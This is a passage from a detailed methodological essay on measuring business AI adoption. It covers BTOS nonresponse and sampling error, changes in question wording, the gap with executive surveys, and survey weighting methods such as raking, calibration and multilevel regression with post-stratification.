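If AI users are 1.5 times as likely as non-users to answer the survey (*k* = 1.5), a measured adoption rate of 18% means a true rate of 12.8%. The true rate is 9.9% if users are twice as likely to answer, and 30.5% if they are half as likely. A change in *k* can also create a false trend. If true adoption stays at 18% while *k* rises from 1 to 1.2, the measured rate rises from 18% to almost 21%.

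Analysts can partly test whether the weights correct for nonresponse, because the register holds facts about firms that didn't answer. They can compare weighted respondents with the full sample on characteristics that predict AI use but aren't used in the weights. Firm age is a good candidate. In the winter of 2023–24, Bonney and colleagues found that 7.1% of the youngest firms used AI, compared with 2.8% of the oldest. If the youngest firms' share of weighted respondents had been ten percentage points too low and the oldest firms' share ten points too high, the estimate would have been 0.4 points too low, against a national rate of about 5%. Analysts could also compare payroll per employee and recent growth.

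A mismatch would show the likely direction of the bias, and the Bureau could add the characteristic to its weights. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because some selection could remain. The repeated invitations allow another check. If firms that answered once in a year reported much less AI use than firms that answered every time, the many that never answered would probably use it even less. Stronger tests require another source, such as the Annual Business Survey, with AI answers from firms that did not respond to BTOS.

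These checks have become more important as response rates have fallen. After the first year of BTOS, the Census Bureau expected at least 30% of firms to respond. Bonney and colleagues reported a rate of about 16% for the winter of 2023–24, and it was around 10% two years later. The survey's scope also changed after the first year, so growing reluctance to respond may not explain the whole decline.

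Other official surveys have the same problem. In the BLS monthly employment survey, the share of selected employers that agree to take part fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to Brynjolfsson. In an average month of 2024, only 60% of the employers that had agreed sent their data in time for the first estimate, so it used answers from roughly a quarter of the employers selected.

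The BLS can detect and correct the resulting errors in ways the Census Bureau can't for AI. It revises each month's figure twice as late answers arrive, whereas the Census Bureau discards BTOS answers that miss the deadline. Once a year the BLS also aligns its employment estimates with counts from unemployment insurance records, which cover more than 95% of US employment. No comparable count of AI users exists, so an error in the BTOS adoption rate could persist for years without anyone noticing.

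### Few large firms in each round

Roughly 440 BTOS responses per round, or 2.2%, come from firms with at least 250 employees. Firms of that size employ 56% of the country's roughly 131 million private-sector workers, so each of these responses represents almost 170,000 workers. Each response from a firm with fewer than 50 employees represents about 2,000.

At an adoption rate of 12%, the standard error for 440 firms is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 440), or 1.5 percentage points. The Census Bureau's methodology describes 90% confidence intervals, which extend 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. From one round, we could therefore conclude only that the rate was probably between 9.5% and 14.5%. At a rate of 40%, the standard error is 2.3 points.

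Averaging six rounds reduces the standard error because each round goes to a different panel. Six rounds cover the entire sample once, with about 2,600 answers from large firms, and the standard error of a 12% estimate falls from 1.5 points to 1.5/√6, or 0.6 points. But the average describes a 12-week period, so it reacts slowly to change.

These calculations treat the respondents as a simple random sample, but unequal weights usually make the true standard errors larger. The Bureau uses a method that takes the weights into account. It divides the sample into ten groups, recalculates the adoption rate leaving out each group in turn, and derives the standard error from the spread of the ten results.

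Giving large firms a higher chance of selection would reduce the noise. There are about 53,000 firms with at least 250 employees, and BTOS draws about 11,000 of them. Including them all would increase the total sample by less than 4%. If they answered at the same rate as now, each round would have more than 2,100 large respondents, and the standard error for an estimate of 12% would fall from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points. However, this would increase the burden on those firms. The Bureau currently keeps businesses out of the sample for at least a year after their time in it, and firms selected with certainty would get no such break.

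Small samples also leave gaps in the published tables. Goldschlag found that about 28% of state-level observations were missing. The Bureau withholds some figures to protect confidentiality, and it suppresses any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate itself. Because of the standard-error rule, averages of published cells can overstate adoption where samples are small. Under the simple formula for the standard error, a cell with 30 answers could be published if four firms used AI but not if three did. If the true rate were 10%, readers would see a figure only in rounds when the estimate was 13% or higher.

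### The apparent fall in AI use in 2025

In September 2025, many readers took a fall in the large-firm figures as evidence that companies were giving up on AI. *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, a chart by Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showed a six-survey average of the BTOS rate by firm size. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, described a drop from 13.5% to about 12% among companies with more than 250 employees, but said it "might be a blip". Gizmodo ran the less cautious headline *AI Use at Large Companies Is in Decline, Census Bureau Says*. None of the three mentioned a standard error.

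The individual rounds varied much more than their average. Voronoi, a site for sharing charts, reported 15% for early June and 9% for mid-August. Some of that drop may be chance, because the dates span six rounds, and the highest and lowest of six readings differ even when adoption is unchanged. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the expected gap is about four points, and chance alone would produce a gap of six or more slightly more than 5% of the time. When the software blogger Willison (2025) plotted the single rounds in *Recreating the Apollo AI adoption rate chart with GPT-5, Python and Pyodide*, the last reading rose while Apollo's average was still falling.

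The fall in the average is harder to dismiss as noise. Consecutive averages share most of their rounds, so the standard error of the change depends on how far apart the peak and the final average were. If they were three rounds apart, the fall of 1.5 points was 2.3 standard errors, and if they were six rounds apart, it was 1.6. The common threshold of two standard errors for ruling out chance is too low when the starting point was chosen because it was the highest in a two-year series. Unequal weights would also make both ratios smaller.

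The Census Bureau also replaced the entire sample on July 14, 2025, in the middle of the supposed decline, so the final average in Apollo's chart combined three rounds from the old sample with three from the new one. Firms still answering in the last months of the old sample had received several invitations, while those in the new sample were getting their first, some by post. Different kinds of firms may have answered, so part of the fall could reflect a change in respondents instead of a change in AI use. However, Kahn noted that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months didn't dip. This doesn't fit a change in respondents or a real retreat particularly well, because firms less interested in AI should have reported lower expectations too.

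Large firms may have paused their adoption of AI in the summer of 2025, but the decline didn't continue. Willison's November 2026 update of the chart shows the large-firm average still around 12% to 13% when the old series ended in the autumn of 2025. Later levels aren't comparable because the question changed, but under the new wording the average rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. If the number of large respondents stayed near 440 per round, that increase is about eight standard errors, far too large to be sampling noise.

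## Question wording and respondents, which weights cannot correct

Weights change only how much each answer counts. If two surveys disagree because one asked a broader question, giving small firms more weight won't reconcile them. Before reweighting, an analyst should therefore work out how much of the gap between the surveys comes from the mix of firms and how much from similar firms answering differently.

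Suppose surveys A and B divide firms into the same cells. Let *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* be cell *i*'s share of each sample, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* the adoption rates that the two surveys find there. Survey B's overall rate exceeds survey A's by

gap = Σ (*Bᵢ* − *Aᵢ*) × *aᵢ* + Σ *Bᵢ* × (*bᵢ* − *aᵢ*)

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of firms, and the second is the effect of different answers within cells. Suppose small firms make up 90% of survey A and 50% of survey B. In survey A, 10% of small firms and 30% of large ones say they use AI, or 12% overall. In survey B, which has a broader question, the shares are 20% and 50%, or 35% overall. Of the 23-point gap, 8 points come from the mix and 15 from the answers.

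Reweighting survey B to survey A's mix lowers its rate to 23%, still almost double survey A's. The drop is 12 points instead of 8 because survey B found higher rates among the large firms, which count for less after reweighting. An analyst who blamed the whole gap on sampling might keep adding weighting variables until the two rates agreed, but the resulting figure would not be a valid answer to either survey's question.

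The second sum can also include residual selection, since firms of the same size may differ in how much they like new technology. Separating this selection from the effect of the question requires putting both questions to the same kind of firm.

### From production to any business function

On November 17, 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in "any of its business functions," but kept the same two-week period and examples of AI. Goldschlag reports that the measured rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in the first round with the new question.

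A little of that rise was probably real, since the old series had grown by 3.9 points in a year, or roughly 0.6 points every two months. That leaves between six and seven points to attribute to the new wording.

Besides changing the wording, the Census Bureau added its AI supplement on November 17 and kept it until February 8, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). In *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, a filing to the White House budget office, the bureau estimated that the supplement would take 20 minutes to complete. A long questionnaire about AI might discourage firms that don't use it from responding, which would raise the measured rate of AI use.

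If the supplement inflated the rate, the rate should have fallen when the supplement ended. In Kent Applied's table of Census figures it fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, but those two rounds went to different panels of firms. The second panel's rate had been 17.3% twelve weeks earlier. Across all six panels, the average rose from 17.9% with the supplement to 18.9% in the next twelve weeks. Later twelve-week increases were larger, at 1.9 and 2.5 points, so the supplement may have inflated the first figures by about a point, but it can't explain most of a seven-point jump.

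Allen found that the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. A likely reason for the larger percentage rise in manufacturing is that the old question missed firms that used AI only outside production, such as a bottling plant that used it for invoices. The old question already counted a law firm that drafted contracts with AI, because the firm was using it to produce its service.

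The Census Bureau started a new series instead of converting the old one. A single conversion factor would have failed because rates rose by different factors in different sectors. The national rate rose by a factor of about 1.7. Multiplying the old sector rates by that factor would have given 39% for professional services and 8% for manufacturing, but the new question produced rates of 33% and 12%. Separate factors for each sector would be noisy, since Goldschlag puts the standard errors of sector rates at one to three percentage points.

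### The comparison with Europe

Eurostat's business survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose, and asks those that do which business functions they use AI for. Among AI users in the European Union, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organizing business processes, 23% in accounting and about 21% in production, according to the St. Louis Fed. The share of European firms using AI for any purpose is therefore about five times the share using it in production.

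Across European countries, the share of firms using AI in production is closely related to the share using it for any purpose, so the St. Louis Fed's economists used that relationship to predict the second share for the United States. About 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, which implied that 34% used it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau asked about use for any purpose that November, it found 17%. The true shortfall is larger than the gap between those two figures, because production use had reached 10% by October, and the same method then predicts about 45%.

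Eurostat excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from BTOS as well makes little difference, so their exclusion doesn't explain the shortfall. The St. Louis Fed's economists suggest that a list of specific technologies reminds respondents of uses that a general question misses. They point to the higher adoption rates in the two BTOS supplements, which asked more detailed questions.

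The European ratio may also be a poor guide to American answers. The European questionnaire lists production beside marketing and accounting, so firms know that these are separate. An American firm that was asked only about "producing goods or services" had nowhere else to report its marketing chatbot, and some such firms probably answered yes. If so, the old American rate included some uses outside production, and the prediction of 34% is too high. This would explain why the American rate rose by a factor of 1.7 instead of five, but so would a new question that still misses many uses. Only a test of both questionnaires on similar firms could show which explanation matters more.

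### Dividing the gap between 18% and 78%

At the end of 2025, the BTOS rate and the headline rate from the Atlanta Fed's executive survey were 60 percentage points apart. Other results from the same two surveys fall between these rates, so the gap can be divided into steps.

| Measure | Rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS: firm uses AI in a business function, firm-weighted | 18% | |
| BTOS: the same, employment-weighted | 32% | 14 points |
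| BTOS: workers use AI in their tasks, employment-weighted | 41% | 9 points |
| Executive survey: firm uses large language models, employment-weighted | 54% | 13 points |
| Executive survey: firm uses any listed technology, employment-weighted | 78% | 24 points |

Firm size explains 14 points of the gap, the difference that employment weighting makes. Allen thought that differences in samples and units of analysis were probably the main reason for the gap. Allen wrote in April 2026, a month before the Census Bureau released the supplement's results, and so could not check this view against the 32%.

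Comparing the surveys without employment weights gives a similar answer. The executives' equal-weighted rate of 69.4% is 39 percentage points above the 30.5% calculated earlier by applying BTOS rates to the same mix of firm sizes, even though the BTOS answers are almost a year newer. Sector mix is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because Yotzov and colleagues show that the executive panel closely matches the distribution of American firms across industries.

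Allen's explanation works better for the gap between executives and workers. The executives' rate for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is 54%, only 13 points above the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI for their jobs. The executives' rate should be higher because it is weighted by employment.

The next nine points in the table come from the question alone, since both rates describe the same firms in the same survey. The employment-weighted rate was 32% when Bonney and colleagues measured whether the firm used AI in a business function, and 41% when they measured whether workers used it in their tasks. Counting firms with either kind of use would raise the rate further, but to at most 73%, which is still below the executives' 78%. Reaching 73% would require that no firm had both kinds of use, which is impossible given how closely the two are connected.

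The last 24 points come from firms whose executives ticked some technology other than large language models. The other options were machine learning for data processing, image processing, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". A factory manager might tick "robotics" for a welding arm that a BTOS respondent would not think of as AI. However, BTOS gives machine learning as an example of AI, so some of these firms would count as adopters there too. The longer list therefore explains at most 24 points, leaving 13 to 37 points to be explained by differences in who answers, how they answer and who joins the panel.

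### Who answers and who joins

*Firm Data on AI* covers nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Adoption was highest in the United States, followed by the United Kingdom at 71%, Germany at 65% and Australia at 59%. On average, 41% of firms used large language models to generate text, about 30% used machine learning to process data, 9% used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know the most about their own firms. In the American panel, 70% of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The person who completes BTOS at a large company may know less about what other departments do.

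About 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents answered "do not know" about AI use in late 2025, according to Allen. Dropping them would raise the firm-weighted rate from 18% to about 20%, and counting all of them as AI users would raise it to 28% or 29%. Neither adjustment corrects for respondents who wrongly answered "no" because they didn't know a colleague used a chatbot.

German data partly test whether better-informed respondents and a list of technologies can explain the gap. Eurostat's survey also uses a list and is meant for the person in charge of information technology. In early 2025 it found that 26% of German firms used AI, 39 points below the executives' answer of January 2026. Some of this difference is growth in AI use, since the rate in the British executive panel rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months. Employment weighting may account for another nine points, as it does in the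 American panel. If both adjustments hold for Germany, about 20 points remain that neither the list nor the respondents' knowledge explains well.

Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use. Allen suggests that companies worried about security once discouraged such reports, but that senior leaders may now want to present AI as a way to become more efficient. The executive survey asks about the respondent's own use before the firm's, which could lead a finance chief to count an occasional chatbot query as use by the company. However, 89% of the executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, and people exaggerating to look modern would probably have claimed some benefit.

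The executives who join a panel may differ from those who decline. The Atlanta Fed verifies the identities of its unpaid panelists, which keeps out the impostors who can swamp paid online surveys. Yotzov and colleagues show that the panel's answers on sales and employment have tracked national figures for ten years. This is good evidence that the panel represents business conditions, but not that it represents technology use. In the British panel, higher productivity, higher wages and younger directors predicted AI use even after accounting for firm size and industry. A panel could therefore match the economy on size and industry and still contain too many firms with these traits.

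The more of the gap other explanations cover, the less selection is needed to explain the rest. To turn a true rate of 41% into a measured 54%, AI-using firms would have to be 1.7 times as likely as similar non-users to join the panel and answer, which is easy to believe. To turn 32% into 78%, they would have to be 7.5 times as likely, which is hard to believe. Selection into the panel could therefore plausibly explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

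### The change to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Since October 19, BTOS has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". On its BTOS page, which Willison quotes, the Census Bureau attributes the new wording to this order.

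The Bureau changed the examples at the same time. The old question listed technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one describes uses, including data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. These examples could remind firms of uses they would otherwise overlook, but the new term could lead some firms to answer no. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A plumber who uses a chatbot to write quotes may not think of it as superintelligence, even with the explanation in brackets.

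The first results under the new wording were due on November 5, and Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) reported another release on November 19. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two rounds with the new wording.

Whether this is a break depends on the comparison. A straight line through the previous six rounds predicts 25.1% and 25.7%, so the new wording may have lowered the rate by up to a percentage point. But the two panels that answered had reported 21.8% and 22.4% twelve weeks earlier, so their rates rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points. That is about the same as the average twelve-week rise of 2.5 points just before the change, which suggests the wording had no effect. Two larger effects could also have offset each other, if the new term lowered the rate and the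 new examples raised it.

Sector figures are even harder to interpret. The rate in health care and social assistance fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but the 27.6% was almost three points above the previous round's rate. The panel that reported 24.6% had reported 23.5% twelve weeks earlier, so its rate rose.

### Asking both wordings at once

An agency can measure the effect of a new wording by giving the old question to a random half of its sample and the new one to the other half. Chance alone decides which firms get which question, so the halves have nearly the same mix of sizes, sectors and attitudes to technology. They also answer in the same two weeks, so growth in AI use can't be mistaken for an effect of the wording. The difference between their rates estimates that effect, with a standard error of

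√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of answers.

Each half of a BTOS round would have about 10,000 answers. With rates of 10% and 17%, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be about 0.5 points, so a single round in November 2025 would have measured the seven-point jump well. The effect of the "Super Intelligence" wording is probably much smaller. At a rate of 25%, the standard error from one round would be 0.6 points, too large to detect a one-point effect reliably. Six rounds would reduce it to 0.25 points. Unequal weights would make all of these standard errors somewhat larger.

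In October the Bureau changed both the term and the examples, so a test of the change should use four random groups instead of two. One group would get the old term with the old examples, one the new term with the new examples, and the other two the mixed versions. The Bureau could then estimate the effect of each change separately.

A split sample connects two series reliably only near the date of the test. At the start of 2024, the old question gave a rate of 4.6%. Adding the seven-point difference from late 2025 gives an estimate of about 12% for any-purpose use, while multiplying by the ratio of 1.7 gives 8%. The test can't show which is right, because the wording may have had a different effect two years earlier. Repeating the split periodically would show whether the effect is changing.

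The same method could settle much of the argument about the 60-point gap. If the Census Bureau gave the executives' list of technologies to a random half of the BTOS sample, the difference between the halves would show how much the list adds to reported AI use among otherwise similar firms. Addressing a random subset of those questionnaires to a named senior executive would show how much the result depends on who answers.

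## Reweighting a sample that was not drawn at random

Executive panels and payroll records have no design weights, but analysts can construct weights if they know enough about the whole population, such as how many firms it has of each size and sector. The methods for doing this require different information and fail in different ways.

In an invented example, an economy has 60,000 firms, all consultancies or retailers. An accounting-software company asks its customers whether they use AI, and 600 answer.

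| Kind of firm | Firms in the economy | Firms in the sample | Sampled firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large consultancies | 3,000 | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| Small consultancies | 15,000 | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Large retailers | 9,000 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Small retailers | 33,000 | 100 | 10 (10%) |

In the unweighted sample, 270 of 600 firms use AI, or 45%.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification requires the population count for every cell, meaning every combination of size and sector. The analyst divides that count by the number of sampled firms in the cell and gives each of those firms the result as its weight. A large consultancy then stands for 10 firms, a small consultancy for 150, a large retailer for 90 and a small retailer for 330. The estimated adoption rate is

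(210 × 10 + 30 × 150 + 20 × 90 + 10 × 330) / 60,000 = 19.5%

This is correct, apart from sampling error, if every cell contains some sampled firms and, within each cell, being in the sample is unrelated to using AI.

Statisticians call the condition about AI use "missing at random". Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, warn against confusing this with "randomly missing". The condition allows large consultancies to be far more likely than small retailers to buy the software, as long as AI users and non-users of the same kind are equally likely to buy it. If the true rate of AI use among small retailers is 5% and the sample shows 10% because AI users were more likely to buy the software, the weighted estimate is 2.75 points too high. The same error adds only 0.8 points to the unweighted rate, since small retailers make up a sixth of the sample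 but 55% of the economy.

A cell may be empty by chance or because its firms could never have entered the sample. In either case, analysts usually merge it with another cell or stop using the full set of cells, according to *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019). If the sample had no small retailers and the analyst merged them with large ones, the large retailers' 20% rate would apply to the whole sector, and the estimate would be 25%.

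### Raking

Statistical agencies often publish the number of firms by size and the number by sector, but not the number in each combination. Suppose the analyst knows only that there are 12,000 large and 48,000 small firms, and that 18,000 firms are consultancies and 42,000 are retailers. These totals are called margins. The analyst cannot post-stratify by size and sector together without the count for each combination, but can still use raking, which requires only the margins.

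Raking starts with equal weights, here 100 for each of the 600 firms. The analyst multiplies the weights of large firms by one factor and those of small firms by another to correct both size totals. Doing the same for the two sectors corrects the sector totals but makes the size totals wrong again, so the analyst repeats both steps until the weights stop changing.

| | Start | Match size | Match sector | Match size | Match sector | Final |
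|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large consultancies | 100 | 30 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Small consultancies | 100 | 240 | 130.9 | 124.6 | 120.5 | 120 |
| Large retailers | 100 | 30 | 46.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 60 |
| Small retailers | 100 | 240 | 373.3 | 355.4 | 360.7 | 360 |
| Estimated adoption rate | 45% | 27.5% | 20.1% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 21% |

Raking gives 21%, compared with 19.5% from post-stratification. Both sets of weights match the margins exactly, but the raked sample represents 6,000 large consultancies when the economy has 3,000. In the sample, the ratio of large to small firms is three times as high among consultancies as among retailers. Raking preserves that pattern because it multiplies the weights of all large firms by the same factors, whatever their sector. In the economy, the ratio is lower among consultancies than among retailers. The sample may differ because the software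 company's sales staff had targeted large consultancies.

With only the margins, the analyst could not know which estimate was better. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, proposes reporting the full range of estimates that the known totals allow. In the example, the economy could have from zero to 12,000 large consultancies. Each extra thousand raises the estimated adoption rate by half a percentage point, so the range runs from 18% to 24%. Raking happens to give an estimate in the middle of this range, but Marbach notes that this is no special reason to think it is right.

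The range is wide because the gap in adoption between large and small firms is 40 points among consultancies but only 10 among retailers. If 40% of large consultancies used AI, the gap would be 10 points in both sectors, and every possible table would give 18%. Marbach found the same pattern with Swiss referendums, where the census counts people by age, sex and education but not by political party. The ranges were narrow when the statistical model assumed that party had the same effect in every group, and much wider without that assumption. Since the effect of firm size on AI use varies by sector, analysts who rake to separate size and sector totals should calculate this range.

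Raking has advantages even when the full counts are available, because it needs enough firms in each size class and each sector but not in every combination. This makes it less likely to give a handful of firms very large weights. However, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to weighting software from Meta, advise against using raked weights for subgroups. In the example, raked weights would give a poor estimate of how many large consultancies use AI, because the weighted count of such firms is off by a factor of two.

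### Calibration

Post-stratification and raking are both cases of calibration, a general method that Deville and Särndal (1990) set out in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*. The analyst starts with a weight *dₖ* for each sampled firm *k* and looks for new weights *wₖ* that are as close as possible to the old ones while satisfying

Σ *wₖxₖ* = *X*

Here *xₖ* lists the firm's characteristics and *X* gives the known population totals. The characteristics can be categories, such as being a retailer, or quantities, such as payroll or number of employees. An analyst could therefore make the sample match the economy's total employment as well as its number of firms.

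"As close as possible" requires a measure of distance. A common choice is the sum of (*wₖ* − *dₖ*)²/*dₖ*, which penalizes large changes. Another measure, based on the logarithm of *wₖ*/*dₖ*, leads to raking. If *X* contains the count for every cell, both measures give the post-stratification weights.

When a sample has no design weights, analysts typically start from equal ones, and *Kpop* (2021), a paper on a related weighting method, recommends this. In the example, starting from weights of 100 and matching the margins with the squared distance gives weights of 0 for large consultancies, 180 for small consultancies, 120 for large retailers and 300 for small retailers. The estimated adoption rate is 18%, the bottom of the possible range, and half the sample has zero weight. If the economy had 9,000 large firms instead of 12,000, each large consultancy would have a weight of −6.

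Deville and Särndal acknowledged that the squared distance can produce negative weights and that raking can produce extremely large ones. They suggested limiting how far each weight may move. Strict limits can make it impossible to match every total. *weightflow* (Ferreira 2026) describes weighting software by a statistician at Uruguay's national statistics office. The software includes an option to miss some totals slightly to keep the weights steadier.

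Deville and Särndal also proved that in large samples the choice of distance hardly matters. That result applies to probability samples, where the design weights come close to the known totals and need only small corrections. In the example, equal weights imply 40,000 large firms instead of 12,000. The gap between 18% and 21% would remain even if the sample were a hundred times larger with the same mix of firms. Särndal recalls in *Comments on “Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics”* (2023) that the original theory assumed ideal conditions, including a response from every sampled unit. Statisticians later extended it to nonresponse.

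Calibration weights don't depend on the answers to the survey, which *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) treats as one of their defining features. One set of weights can therefore serve every question in a survey, and analysts can't tune the weights to get a preferred adoption rate unless they choose the characteristics to weight on with the result in mind.

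### What extreme weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it depends more heavily on a few firms. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted firms that would give about the same precision:

*n*ₑ = (Σ *wₖ*)² / Σ *wₖ*²

*n*ₑ equals the actual sample size when all the weights are equal. With the post-stratification weights in the example, it is 60,000² / 13,980,000, or about 258 firms instead of 600. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, but in the example the firms with the largest weights seldom use AI. The formula therefore makes the estimate look less precise than it is, giving a standard error of 2.5 points, while a calculation that treats each cell separately gives 2.1.

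The loss would be much worse if the sample included only two small retailers instead of 100. Each would have a weight of 16,500, and the effective size of the sample of 502 firms would fall to about seven. The estimated adoption rate would be 14% if neither retailer used AI, 41.5% if one did, and 69% if both did.

Analysts often cap extreme weights, which is called trimming. Here, a cap of 2,000 raises the effective sample size to 87 but cuts small retailers' share of the weighted sample from 55% to 13%. The estimate would then average about 28% when the true rate is 19.5%, so the cap mostly replaces noise with bias. Ferreira describes several rules for choosing a cap, including one that minimizes the estimated sum of variance and squared bias.

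Standard errors should also reflect that the analyst estimated the weights from the sample. A different sample would have led to different raking factors and a different cap. Ferreira's software accounts for this by resampling the data many times and repeating the entire weighting process each time.

### Weights from a modeled chance of being in the sample

Crossing ten sectors with five size classes, four age groups and 50 states makes 10,000 cells, too many for most samples to fill. An alternative is to model each firm's chance of being in the sample and use one divided by that chance as a participation weight.

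Estimating each firm's chance of participating requires data on the characteristics of firms in the convenience sample and, from another source, the same data for the population. A register would provide this for every firm, but a probability sample with design weights is enough, and it doesn't need to have asked about AI. The analyst typically fits a logistic regression, in which a firm's log odds of participating are a weighted sum of its characteristics. If the model has a separate term for every cell, the weights are the same as in post-stratification. For example, the sample contains 300 of the 3,000 large consultancies, so each has an estimated 10% chance of participating and a weight of 10. The model can also use numbers such as a firm's age or recent growth without dividing them into classes.

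Chen and colleagues use the probability sample's design weights to make that sample represent all the firms whose characteristics the analyst can't see. They show that a simpler method, which pools the two samples and predicts which one each firm came from without using the weights, gives biased estimates.

Participation weights fail when the model omits something that affects both participation and the outcome. In simulations with a population of 20,000, Chen and colleagues left out one of the four characteristics that determined who took part, and the weighted estimates were badly biased. A very small estimated chance of taking part also causes problems. A firm with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 firms, and a slight error in the model can double or halve that number.

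### Regression for thin cells

Another approach, multilevel regression with post-stratification, predicts AI use in each cell instead of weighting the firms. The analyst models AI use based on characteristics such as firm size and sector, predicts the adoption rate in every cell, and averages the predictions, weighted by the cells' population counts. Political scientists often use this method to estimate opinion in small areas from national polls.

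The model helps because it draws on similar cells when one has few firms. If a cell has *n* sampled firms with an adoption rate of *r*, and the rest of the data suggest a rate of *m*, a simple version of the prediction is

(*n* × *r* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*)

The number *k* sets how much the prediction relies on other cells, and the model estimates *k* from how much the cells differ. Suppose both small retailers in the extreme case used AI. If *m* is 12% and *k* is 20, the predicted rate for small retailers is (2 × 100 + 20 × 12) / 22, or 20%, instead of 100%. The overall estimate falls from 69% to 25%. Statisticians call this method partial pooling. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) places it between ordinary post-stratification, which estimates every cell separately, and complete pooling, which ignores differences between cells.

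For an empty cell, *n* is zero and the prediction is *m*. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) reports that analysts usually predict for all population cells, including those with no sampled units, because this improves on using only the cells they observed. But if an empty cell differs from the rest in a way the model doesn't capture, analysts can't detect the error from the sample. Like post-stratification, the method needs the full population counts. It also needs a new model for each survey question.

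### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines a model of AI use with a model of participation, and it is right in large samples if either model is right. The analyst predicts AI use for the whole population, averages the predictions, and then adds a correction based on the sampled firms:

estimate = average prediction in the population + weighted average of (actual − predicted) in the sample

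The correction applies participation weights to the prediction errors in the sample. If the predictions are right, these errors average out to zero even with poor weights. If the weights are right, the weighted average error shows how far off the average prediction is, and the correction removes that amount.

For example, suppose the analyst's model of AI use in the software company's sample ignores sector and predicts 57.5% for every large firm and 20% for every small one, the rates in the unweighted sample. The average prediction for the economy is 27.5%, which is 8 points too high. With the correct weights of 10, 150, 90 and 330, the average error in the sample is −8 points, and adding it to the average prediction gives an estimate of 19.5%. If instead the predictions are right for each cell but all the weights are equal, the average prediction is already 19.5% and the correction is zero.

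When both models are wrong, the protection disappears. Size-only predictions with equal weights give 27.5%, because the prediction errors cancel out within each size class of the unweighted sample. Chen and colleagues found that their doubly robust estimator performed well when at least one model was right, but they didn't simulate the case where both were wrong. With real data, both are quite likely to be wrong, because the same unrecorded trait, such as a manager's enthusiasm for technology, can affect both AI use and participation.

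### A test with a known answer

Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested several of these methods on census data for nearly 1.5 million Californians. They knew the true share of people with means-tested public health coverage in each of 281 areas, and tried to estimate it using simulated convenience samples of about 74,000 people and probability samples of about 7,300. Income strongly affected who entered the convenience samples, but the models could use only age, race and sex. The researchers set three levels of selection to match the range of errors in real opt-in surveys.

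The table gives the statewide bias of the raw convenience sample, then the typical error of each method's estimates for single areas. The typical errors are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| | Mild selection | Typical selection | Extreme selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the raw convenience sample | 3.0 | 6.1 | 19.0 |
| Regression on the probability sample alone | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
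| Regression on both samples, with participation weights | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Regression with post-stratification on the convenience sample | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Regression on both samples, with participation weights that also use the outcome | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

With mild selection, the convenience sample was clearly worth having. With typical selection, ten times as much data barely improved on the small probability sample, and with extreme selection it made the estimates three times worse. Even with typical selection, the 95% intervals from regression with post-stratification on the convenience sample contained the true value only 32% of the time.

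Kish's formula does not account for selection bias, because it measures only the noise from unequal weights. For an unweighted sample of 74,000, it gives an effective size of 74,000. Using a measure that includes selection bias, Kawano and colleagues also found that the typical convenience sample was equivalent to a random sample of 64 people.

The last row of the table suggests a better use of convenience data on AI. When the probability sample also records the outcome, analysts can include that outcome in the participation model and correct for AI users being more likely to take part. BTOS asks about AI use, so it could serve as the probability sample. But the two sources would have to define AI use the same way, and a survey question and a record of software payments do not.

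### Three surveys of businesses

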